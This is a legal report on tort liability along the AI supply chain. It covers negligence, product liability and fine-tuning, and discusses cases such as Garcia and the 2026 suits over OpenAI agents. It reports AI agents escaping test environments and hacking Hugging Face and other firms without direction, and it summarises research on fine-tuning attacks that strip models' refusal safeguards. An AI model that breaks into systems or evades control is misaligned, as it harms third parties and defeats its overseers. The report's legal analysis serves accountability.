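# Tort liability along the AI supply chain: fine-tuners, tool providers, cloud companies and chip makers

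## The suppliers behind an AI system and what a tort claim requires

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Tort law covers harm from artificial intelligence, just as it covers car crashes and surgical mistakes. An AI system rarely comes from a single company. One firm designs the chips, another manufactures them and a third rents out the computers that contain them, while other firms train the model, adapt it, connect it to outside software and deploy it. These firms form the AI supply chain, and any of them might in principle have to pay damages when the system injures someone.

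Lawyers have so far concentrated on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developer is the usual defendant because it made the model and can generally afford to pay damages. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) covers how American tort law applies to these developers. It lists fine-tuners, providers of tools for AI agents, cloud companies and chip manufacturers among the others that tort law might reach, but leaves them for later work. Judges in the 50 states make most American tort law, so the same claim can succeed in one state and fail in another. The European Union relies more on legislation.

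### From chip to injury

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. The map is incomplete because private deals leave no public trace and the search started from 36 model providers. But only a few roles in the chain matter for a tort claim.

| Actor | What it supplies | To whom | Usual contract |
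|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer and foundry | Processors for training and running models | Cloud companies, server makers, large developers | Sale of goods |
| Cloud compute provider | Time on computers full of those processors | Developers, fine-tuners, deployers | Rental, metered by use |
| Frontier developer | A model, as an online service or a download | Fine-tuners, deployers, the public | Service terms with usage fees, or a licence |
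| Fine-tuner | A model adapted to a particular job | Deployers | Software licence or subscription |
| Tool provider | Software through which an AI system acts | Fine-tuners, deployers | Subscription, or a free licence |
| Deployer | The working system | Its customers or its own staff | Terms of service, or employment |
| User | Goals and instructions | The system | Acceptance of the deployer's terms |

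Data suppliers belong in the chain as well, but the disputes about them mostly concern privacy and copyright.

An injured person who isn't a party to these contracts will care less about them than about what each firm could see and change after finishing its part of the work. That is because a judge or jury deciding whether a company was careless looks at what it knew and what it could have done.

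Chip companies see almost nothing of how their chips are used. NVIDIA, AMD and Google design most AI processors, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Once sold, the chips sit in someone else's building and run someone else's code. Researchers have proposed chip components that would let regulators detect large training runs. The idea needs more technical work, and detecting a training run would not show what anyone will do with the model.

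A cloud company sees more because it charges by use, so it already measures its customers' operations, processor hours and energy consumption. It can also cut a customer off at once. But its measurements show only how much computing customers use. To find out what a customer's model is doing, it would have to look far more closely at the work on its servers, including training techniques that the customer treats as trade secrets.

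The frontier developer's control over its model depends on how it releases the model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes the hosted arrangement, in which a business cleans its own data, uploads it to the developer's computers, and pays one fee for the extra training and another for using the result. The developer keeps the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and the adapted model stays on its machines. It can therefore keep monitoring for abuse, tighten its filters or close the account. The developer gives up these controls when it releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. It cannot see who runs a copy or take one back.

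A fine-tuner is a person or company that trains an existing model further to change what it does. This takes far less computing power than training a model from nothing, so small firms can do it. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, for example, both adapt OpenAI models with their own legal data to make assistants for lawyers. The training set for one legal assistant, CoCounsel, consisted of about 30,000 legal questions that lawyers and engineers refined over six months. Because the fine-tuner picks the data and the purpose, it knows better than anyone what it was trying to change, but it may not know what else it changed. A fine-tuner that runs the finished system itself can also monitor and correct it, while one that ships the parameters to a customer can do little more than offer an update.

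Tool providers mostly serve customers who build or run agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps instead of just answering a question. A tool might be a connector (software that links the model to another program, such as a mailbox), a web browser, a payment service or a test environment. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss a wider class of "enabling platforms", which includes online marketplaces and social networks, and regard it as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. These firms keep records of what passed through them, which help to block suspicious transactions and reconstruct events afterwards. But they often cannot tell whether a person or an agent sent a request. A large platform handles billions of transactions, so even a low screening error rate would affect millions of them.

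The deployer, the business that uses the system with customers or in its own work, decides which accounts the agent can reach, how much it may spend and whether a person approves its actions. The user chooses the goal and the agent chooses the means, a distinction Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) draw in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. The agent may change its plan on the way, bring in other AI systems and make payments, so even the people closest to it may not know what it will do next. Reed and colleagues call the person at the far end of the chain the "recipient", who experiences what the system does but had no part in producing it. In many tort cases the recipient will be the plaintiff.

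Knowledge of an AI system's risks is divided among its suppliers and users. Developers know how their models fail but not how they are used. The firms that adapt models are closer to where the harm happens but are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know what they are doing with the system but may not know how it can fail, in part because suppliers keep that information confidential. Nobody knows about some risks, because they arise only when different firms' technologies are combined. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation rather than damages, conclude that putting the whole burden on any one party would make it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. A court hearing a tort claim faces the same difficulty when it decides whether each defendant is liable.

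One company can also fill several roles. Google designs chips, rents out cloud computers, trains the Gemini models and runs the Gemini app. Its dealings with Character Technologies, the start-up behind the chatbot service Character.AI, were more complicated, according to the plaintiff in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Two Google engineers left to found the start-up. Google then supplied it with computing power in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google struck a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehired the founders. Because liability depends on what a company did, Google could be liable for its conduct in one role but not in another.

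### The elements of negligence

Most claims against a supplier would include negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff has to establish a duty of care, a breach of that duty, cause in fact, proximate cause and damage.

Duty is usually the easiest element to state. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and owes that care to anyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14, following months of conversation with Character.AI chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the suit to go forward. Garcia argued that the company had a special relationship with the boy because it controlled the chatbots. The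 court found no authority for that, since the Florida cases on preventing suicide concern hospitals and others with actual custody. But Florida also recognises a duty when someone's activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, if the defendant can control the risk, and the court found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty on that basis. The requirement of control matters most for companies far removed from the injury.

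Breach means falling short of what a reasonably careful company would have done. Courts treat breaking a safety statute, or ignoring standards that the rest of the industry follows, as strong evidence of carelessness. Complying with regulations does not normally rule out breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the care that developers of general-purpose models must take, so for now the parties have to argue mostly by analogy to other industries.

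To prove cause in fact, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. It is not enough that the AI system would not have existed without the chips, and proper care by a chip company is much harder to connect to the injury. Some victims may not even know they could have a claim against an AI supplier, since someone whose bank login was stolen may never find out that AI was involved.

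Proximate cause requires that the harm be connected closely enough to the defendant's conduct for the defendant to be fairly held responsible. Courts mostly ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, after which the model hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this, but a plaintiff could argue that the developer should have foreseen it. When a third party commits the crime that harms the victim, modern courts tend to excuse the defendant only if the crime was unforeseeable. Yet some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability undesirable or unmanageable. Foreseeability is flexible, and judges sometimes use it to express a view about fairness.

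Finally, the damage must be of a kind that the law compensates, such as bodily injury or property damage. Duties concerning emotional and reputational harm are narrower, and many American courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. This could matter for AI agents, which are more likely to empty an account or corrupt a database than to injure someone.

### Product liability, and whether software is a product

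Product liability is a separate set of rules that makes sellers and makers pay for harm from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. Courts examine the product itself, whereas in negligence they examine the defendant's conduct. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like one cracked bottle in a sound batch. It has a design defect if the whole line is dangerous in a way that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided, and a warning defect if the seller failed to warn adequately of a danger. Manufacturing defects should be rare in software, where every copy is the same unless a file is corrupted, so AI cases mainly concern design and warnings.

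Product liability is only partly strict. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict rules and rules that resemble negligence, in proportions that vary by state. Plaintiffs therefore plead both strict liability and negligence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California suit in which two parents blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide, the amended complaint makes a design claim and a warning claim in strict liability and repeats both in negligence. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims may still stand.

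Product liability has advantages for plaintiffs who were not part of the transaction. The Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to protect foreseeable bystanders in 1976 and to cover businesses that lease out defective products in 1994. The court in *Garcia* treated both decisions as examples of how Florida decides whether to extend it further. A warning claim is harder, since the plaintiff must show that the missing warning caused the injury. Garcia could say that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, but a bystander who never used the product has to rely on what someone else would have done with the warning.

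This route requires the defendant to have supplied a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way. A chip is clearly a product. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, the most common view appeared to be that software was not a product unless it came inside a physical object. Courts have long refused to treat ideas and words as products, including in suits that blamed video games for killings, although the disc or cartridge that carries them can be a product.

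That older distinction has helped plaintiffs. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product in a case alleging that its design had distracted a driver, because the complaint was about the app and not about any idea in it. The court in *Garcia* reasoned similarly, treating Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the failure to check users' ages or the characters' imitation of human mannerisms, and not from what the characters expressed. The same approach has support in the much larger litigation over social media and adolescents, which had more than 2,200 active cases in February 2026. The federal judge there looked to how a feature functions and not to whether it is tangible, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. But a California state judge concluded in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service.

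OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT is a product. It made that argument, among others, in October 2026, when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI moved to dismiss again in November. A state court in San Francisco is now handling twelve cases about ChatGPT together, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). An appellate ruling in any of these cases would carry more weight than all the trial-level decisions so far. But it might not settle whether suppliers provide products, because a downloadable file of parameters, a connector and an hour on a rented computer each only partly resemble a consumer app.

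### Contracts and strangers

The companies in the chain have many contracts with one another. A cloud company's terms typically forbid hacking, and a fine-tuner may promise its customer that the system is secure. Someone who is not a party to a contract generally cannot sue for breach of it unless the parties meant to benefit that person. So if a cloud company fails to enforce its ban on hacking, the ban alone does not give the victim of a hack a claim.

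The general duty of care does not come from contract, so a clause that caps a supplier's liability binds the customer who agreed to it but not outsiders. Contracts can still decide who bears the cost in the end. For instance, the deployer may have promised to reimburse the tool provider for any damages the provider has to pay, though this only helps if the deployer has the money.

For much of the nineteenth century, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its direct buyer. The best-known break with this rule was *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which New York's highest court held Buick liable to a motorist who had bought his car from a dealer and was injured when a wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company but could have found the defect by inspecting it.

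### What surviving a motion to dismiss means

Many rulings on AI liability so far, including *Garcia*, are on motions to dismiss, which are early requests to end a case. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether the facts would add up to a plausible legal claim. The judge does not assume that legal conclusions are true, even if the plaintiff labels them as facts.

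In May 2025 most of Garcia's claims passed this test, including two against Google, one as the maker of a component and one for aiding and abetting. Her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress did not. A plaintiff who passes can demand the defendants' internal documents and question their employees under oath, which is expensive and sometimes embarrassing for the defendants and pushes them to settle. But the plaintiff has not yet proved anything. The defendants can contest the claims again once the evidence is in, at trial and on appeal, and other courts can disagree. The judge in *Garcia* explicitly left some points open, declining to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was protected speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raised the possibility that intermediate wins of this kind give plaintiffs "false hope",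 though it also allowed that such suits might overrun the AI industry.

No court will decide who should have won *Garcia*. In January 2026 the parties, including Google as a defendant, agreed to settle it along with four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not immediately available. The vast majority of tort claims settle before judgment, which is one reason the law on a new technology develops slowly. The ruling is still decent evidence that a supplier cannot count on getting out of a case early, but it is poor evidence of who would have won.

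### A purchasing agent that breaks in

Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it into a purchasing agent, which looks for suppliers, writes to them and places orders. A tool provider's connector gives the agent access to email and payments. The agent runs on a chip maker's processors in computers rented from a cloud company. A business, the deployer, uses the agent for its own purchasing. While doing this, the agent breaks into another company's computer systems, although nobody told it to, and causes a $40 million loss. The injured company has no contract with anyone in the chain and had never heard of the agent.

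This scenario is plausible. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in The Times in which OpenAI described a rogue agent that had hacked a rival platform by itself. The stranger wants to recover its $40 million from one or more defendants, and this report uses these facts to assess each supplier's potential liability.

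## Why frontier developers are the usual defendants

In the purchasing-agent example, the company that trained the open-weight model never dealt with the deployer and did none of the fine-tuning. A lawyer for the injured company would probably still sue it, partly because it can pay. The developer also picked the training method, decided how thoroughly to test the model and chose to release it, so the lawyer would have more to criticise in its conduct than in a chip maker's or a cloud company's.

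### Three ways for a developer to be careless

Negligence is the one kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, as Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, illustrate it with three imaginary companies. The first asks its new model to write a computer worm, to find out whether it can, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines around the world. The second releases a model that hacks into bank accounts to make money. The third releases a system without checking carefully for misuse or adding reasonable safeguards, and within months a criminal uses it to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage.

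The worm that escapes from a laboratory is the simplest case, because only the developer was involved. In the misuse case, a criminal uses the developer's system to build the worm and harm the victim. Van der Merwe and colleagues assume that the criminal could not have built it without the system, or with a properly safeguarded version of it. A real plaintiff would have to prove this, and the developer could reply that the criminal would have used a rival's model instead. The developer could also argue that the crime was unforeseeable, but that argument is awkward for companies that publicly warn about this kind of misuse.

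When a model misbehaves on its own, the developer's best defence is that nobody had seen such behaviour before. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told The New York Times, in an article also carried by The Indian Express in October 2026, that a negligence case could be hard to build when a model does something harmful for the first time. Each incident weakens this defence. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions no human directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A developer whose agent hacks a third party after that will struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

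### Negligence or strict liability

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. They consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care would reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since only a few firms do it and the risks may turn out to be unusually large. But courts rarely extend the rule to new activities, and they usually don't apply it to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's hands, so a developer that has released its model would have two good arguments against such a claim.

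Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability would be bad policy here, because frontier models benefit many people who never pay the developer. For instance, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps companies fix them, which makes everyone who relies on the software safer. A strictly liable developer would pay for all the harm but earn only part of the benefit. Suppose a feature is worth $100 million to society, of which the developer earns $10 million, and criminals will use it to do $30 million of damage even if the developer takes every reasonable precaution. Releasing the feature would leave society $70 million better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $20 million, so it would hold the feature back. Under negligence, the developer could release it, since a careful company would have made the same choice.

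The obvious drawback is that the victims of the $30 million of damage get nothing from the developer. Strict liability would compensate them and give developers a reason to consider how much risky work to do, as well as how carefully to do it. Legal scholars including Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson have argued for applying it to advanced AI. Ramakrishnan's argument seems strongest for a released model that the public uses widely. It is weaker for a dangerous experiment inside the developer's laboratory, where outsiders bear some of the risk and get little immediate benefit.

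His other argument is that negligence covers more cases than product liability. Product liability generally requires that someone sell or commercially distribute the product, which leaves out a developer's internal use of its own model, the theft of a model's parameters, and many free open-weight releases. It also directs jurors to the finished product and the consumer's interests, when the real complaint may be about the developer's procedures and the injured person may be a bystander. Some scholars would make developers liable for their models' "torts" as employers are liable for their employees' torts, but then a court would have to decide what counts as carelessness in a model. Negligence avoids these problems and covers careless testing, security and release, and even a decision to give a dangerous but functional model to the wrong customer.

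### Victims whom negligence leaves out

Existing negligence law would still leave some people with no remedy. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a consumer. A human fraudster would be liable, but the agent is not a legal person, and the developer generally owes the consumer no duty because the loss is purely financial. The same gap exists when a chatbot draws a child into sexualised conversations and causes severe distress but no physical injury. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

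This would matter a lot to the company that lost $40 million to the purchasing agent. Breaking into computer systems is a crime when a person does it, so the developer's duty would extend to the loss. As the law stands, the company would have a better chance if it could show damage to its property, such as files the agent corrupted.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule addresses another difficulty, that of proving that the developer was careless. Suppose that a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan expects that the family could usually find enough evidence of carelessness to get to a jury. But the search costs money and may fail, so the developer can settle for less, and some families will never sue. Under the malfunction rule, the family would only have to show that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could then infer carelessness without expert testimony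 or internal documents, though it would not have to. American courts already allow a similar inference under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for instance when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Under a stronger version of the rule, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

Either version works best when only one company's carelessness could explain what happened. If a fine-tuner has retrained the model and a deployer has rewritten its instructions, a break-in suggests that somebody was careless but not who. Beatriz Botero Arcila, a professor at Sciences Po Law School, discusses this "problem of many hands" in *Civil Liability Along the AI Value Chain*, a report for Mozilla. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Botero Arcila observes that an accident may result from several mistakes, and that the opacity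 of AI systems makes them harder to find. The report recommends that companies along the chain share responsibility where a claimant can show fault, and that claimants have better access to evidence and a lighter or reversed burden of proof. In some cases it would go further and apply product liability or strict liability. Ramakrishnan and Botero Arcila both start from fault and make it easier to prove, but a court would still need a way to distinguish between the suppliers.

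### Six facts that separate suppliers

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the Journal of Tort Law, draws on the older law on suppliers of raw materials and components to identify five factors, which are the first five in the table. Continuing control belongs with them, because the court in *Garcia* relied on a company's ability to control a risk when it found that Character Technologies could owe a duty. A judge or jury could use these factors in deciding whether a supplier owed a duty, whether it was careless and whether the harm was foreseeable, but they are not a legal test with a set threshold.

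| Factor | Question | Example of a fact that would hurt a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Relative expertise | Who in the chain understood the danger best? | It knew that the model ignores instructions under pressure, and its customer did not |
| Most efficient stage | At what point would a precaution have cost least and worked best? | Only the supplier could have run the missing test |
| Context of deployment | Where does the system operate, and who is exposed to it? | The supplier marketed a general model to hospitals |
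| Foreseeable use | Should the supplier have expected this use and this risk? | Other customers had reported the same problem |
| Degree of participation | How much did the supplier contribute to the harmful outcome? | Its engineers helped to design the agent |
| Continuing control | Could the supplier still monitor, correct or stop the system? | It received a warning and left the account open |

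A frontier developer that hosts its own model is in a weak position on most of these. It trained the model and ran the safety tests, so it knows the model better than any customer does. Some precautions also make sense only at its stage. Testing whether a model will break into computers to finish a task is expensive and takes skill, so most customers couldn't do it, and it would be wasteful for a thousand of them to repeat it. The developer's participation is also large, since its model makes the decisions that cause the damage. It keeps control of the model for as long as the model stays on its servers.

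A developer's best defence concerns the context of use, because it sells one model for thousands of purposes and usually doesn't choose among them. A deployer can easily set a spending limit on a purchasing agent, for example, while the developer could not set a sensible one without knowing the business. This defence is much weaker if the developer advertises the model for a dangerous use or builds a special version for one customer.

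Foreseeability depends on how specifically the court describes the harm. A developer could not have predicted that a purchasing agent would break into this particular company, but could have predicted that an agent with internet access might hack somebody in pursuit of its goal. Courts generally favour the plaintiff on this point, because they require only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events.

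### When the factors conflict

Developer liability is hardest to assess when the model's weights are open. The developer has the expertise and made the largest contribution to the model, but it no longer controls the copies. It would be unreasonable to blame it for failing to switch off an agent it cannot reach. But it had complete control until the day of release and knew it was about to lose it. A careful company would presumably test more thoroughly before a release it can't reverse. The loss of control therefore removes claims that the developer failed to respond after release, but strengthens claims that it released the model too soon.

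The developer can argue that the model that did the harm may no longer be the model it tested. Legal experts told The New York Times that this makes liability less clear for open models, The Indian Express reported. If the fine-tuner removed the model's safeguards against hacking, even excellent tests of the original would not have revealed a problem. The plaintiff could reply that developers know people strip out safeguards, and that a careful developer would test for that too. In the purchasing-agent example, the claim against the developer depends mainly on whether the original model already tended to break into systems, and whether the developer knew this or never checked. If the tendency came from the fine-tuning, the claim is fairly weak.

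A hosted model can cause the opposite difficulty. Suppose a software company uses one to advise nurses on drug doses. The developer can change the model and see the traffic, but may not know which answers would be dangerous on a particular ward. The software company knows a good deal about medicine but can't retrain the model. Expertise is divided, and control points to the developer as the defendant while knowledge of the setting points to the software company. A court would probably ask what the developer had been told. If the software company had reported wrong doses and the developer did nothing, the developer's control would count heavily against it. If no one had complained, the software company's knowledge of the setting would matter more.

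No such conflict arises when a developer tests its own model on its own computers. The developer has the expertise and chooses the setting, and nobody else can stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face resulted from a test like this.

### The suits and inquiries after the 2026 break-ins

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in that attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models, and OpenAI had left out protections that it builds into the models it releases, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Legal experts told The New York Times that a hack during testing may be a clear-cut case because the developer both made and used the agent, so there is no careless customer to blame.

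Hugging Face had the most natural claim for damages but indicated that it would not bring one. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. Tyler Whitmer, the founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then decided that "somebody" should sue, according to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 29 September. It says that the attack forced it to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public, though it does not claim to have been hacked itself. It seeks a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers.

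LASST's legal argument depends on two California statutes. The state's anti-hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's complaint as calling OpenAI "both the developer and deployer" of the agents. The argument is weakest on knowledge, because Section 1714.46 doesn't establish that OpenAI knew about access that it apparently discovered only afterwards. A negligence claim would not require actual knowledge, since it is enough that OpenAI should have known. Under Section 1714.46, a fine-tuner has plainly "modified" a model, while a company that sold chips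 or rented out servers could argue that it didn't develop, modify or use one. LASST's case is still at an early stage, and OpenAI calls it "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI entities on 16 November, along with 100 unnamed defendants whom the state can identify later. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which under California law means an interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court had ruled on the case as of 17 November, according to the International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

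California does not plead negligence, but much of its complaint covers facts that a victim suing for negligence would need in order to prove foreseeability and breach. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got out.

Florida's Attorney General sued the OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before any of these incidents became public. That complaint was mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users. In September the state cited the break-ins in asking for a much broader remedy, a temporary order against developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state argued it need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, without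 separately proving irreparable harm. The judge had not ruled by the end of September, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and reportedly plans to send demands to other AI companies later, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It also plans to question METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that agents simply "break loose" and has suggested that developers or users can be responsible, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over 'rogue' AI agents*.

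Anthropic's models also hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and a Meta model hacked another company after an outside testing firm misconfigured its environment. The LASST and California suits name neither Anthropic nor Meta, and OpenAI complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whitmer told Politico that LASST's theory would apply to other AI companies' incidents too. The plaintiffs probably chose OpenAI more because of the scale of the Hugging Face attack than because of any legal difference. OpenAI is a more obvious defendant than its suppliers because it was the developer, deployer and user in the Hugging Face test.

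These cases are weak evidence about damages, since none is a claim by a hacked company for its own losses. They do illustrate one of Ramakrishnan's worries about relying on tort law, that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and the state then put the figure in its complaint. A company with poorer records would have had a smaller number to report. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or credibly neutral experts should check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong, because lawsuits alone would reward developers that avoid looking for risks.

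## Fine-tuners: when changing a model makes someone its maker

In the purchasing-agent example, the developer of the original model would point out that somebody else retrained it before the break-in. Manufacturers of factory machines have made the same argument for decades, usually after an employer removed a safety guard and a worker lost a hand. American judges have developed rules for those cases and would probably adapt them to AI models. Under these rules, the manufacturer's liability depends on what the later change did to the product and, in most states, on whether the manufacturer could have expected the change.

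### What fine-tuning does to a model

A model's behaviour comes mainly from its parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts them by training the model on new examples, typically requests paired with good answers, so that similar answers become more likely. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), rank it among the deepest ways to customise a model. By contrast, writing careful prompts or connecting the model to a company's documents leaves the parameters unchanged. Some kinds of fine-tuning also leave the original parameters unchanged and instead train a small add-on module to work alongside them, a difference that could matter in court.

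Many of a model's safeguards sit in the same parameters that fine-tuning changes. Before release, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, but this training doesn't create a separate component that a fine-tuner could leave untouched. Research summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) suggests that safety training is fairly superficial, because it mostly affects the first words of a response and relies on a small share of the parameters. Later training for an unrelated purpose can undo some of it.

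Further training can also make a model more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on improving finished models, in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Most of the improvements raised benchmark scores more than training with five times the computing power would have. So a fine-tuner with a small budget could make a model better at hacking and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

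### Hosted fine-tuning and downloaded weights

When a customer fine-tunes through the developer's own service, the developer can inspect the data, refuse the job and test the new model before anyone uses it. According to Williams and colleagues, many developers already say they monitor customers for violations of their terms and limit how much fine-tuning they allow.

These controls are imperfect. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its online service so that it would act on harmful instructions. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested technical defences for hosted services against customers who mix harmful examples into ordinary data. Some existing defences failed by the fifth pass through the data, while the paper's own defence held for 50 passes. A developer could therefore screen carefully and still miss a determined customer,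 but it would have more trouble explaining why it never screened at all.

A fine-tuner who has downloaded a model's weights doesn't need to send the developer anything. The developer can forbid certain changes in its licence, but it will rarely find out about a breach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards with very little computing power.

Sometimes a third company runs the platform on which a model is fine-tuned. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2, built on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Cursor used a training platform run by Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks was therefore better placed to watch the training than either the developer or the fine-tuner. A plaintiff's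 lawyer would want to know what Fireworks could see and what Moonshot had agreed to.

### How easily safeguards weaken

A few harmful training examples can break the safeguards of small open models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers gave each model only ten. Afterwards Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, complied with more than 70 percent of harmful test requests. A 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese Qwen family complied with 72 to 79 percent, depending on the test, and the safeguards of a 14-billion-parameter version failed to a similar degree.

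Harmless data can have a similar effect, although its size varies a lot. Since 2023 several research groups have found that training on everyday questions and helpful answers can weaken a model's refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that ordinary harmless data did only modest damage. They also found that some of the datasets used in earlier work on harmless training contained examples that a content filter flagged.

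Harmless data that the researchers had specially built did much more damage. In one comparison, they trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on closely matched harmless datasets, one for each copy, and then gave both copies 520 harmful requests. One copy complied with 69 percent of them and the other with 5 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise. The researchers counted any response without a refusal phrase as compliance, which probably overstates the harm.

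Given these results, a fine-tuner can no longer plausibly argue that nobody knew training on harmless data could weaken safeguards. It also needs to test the model after training, because data that passes a check for harmful content can still do damage. But ordinary data usually did modest damage, so a plaintiff can't assume that fine-tuning explains every failure. All the models tested were also much smaller than the best models of 2026, and the researchers measured answers to harmful requests, which is only indirect evidence about an agent that breaks into computers.

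### When a later change protects the original maker

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which has shaped American product liability since 1965, makes a seller strictly liable for a defective product that reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". Courts developed this condition into the doctrine of substantial modification. A manufacturer can escape liability if someone else significantly changed the product after the sale and that change, rather than the original design, caused the injury.

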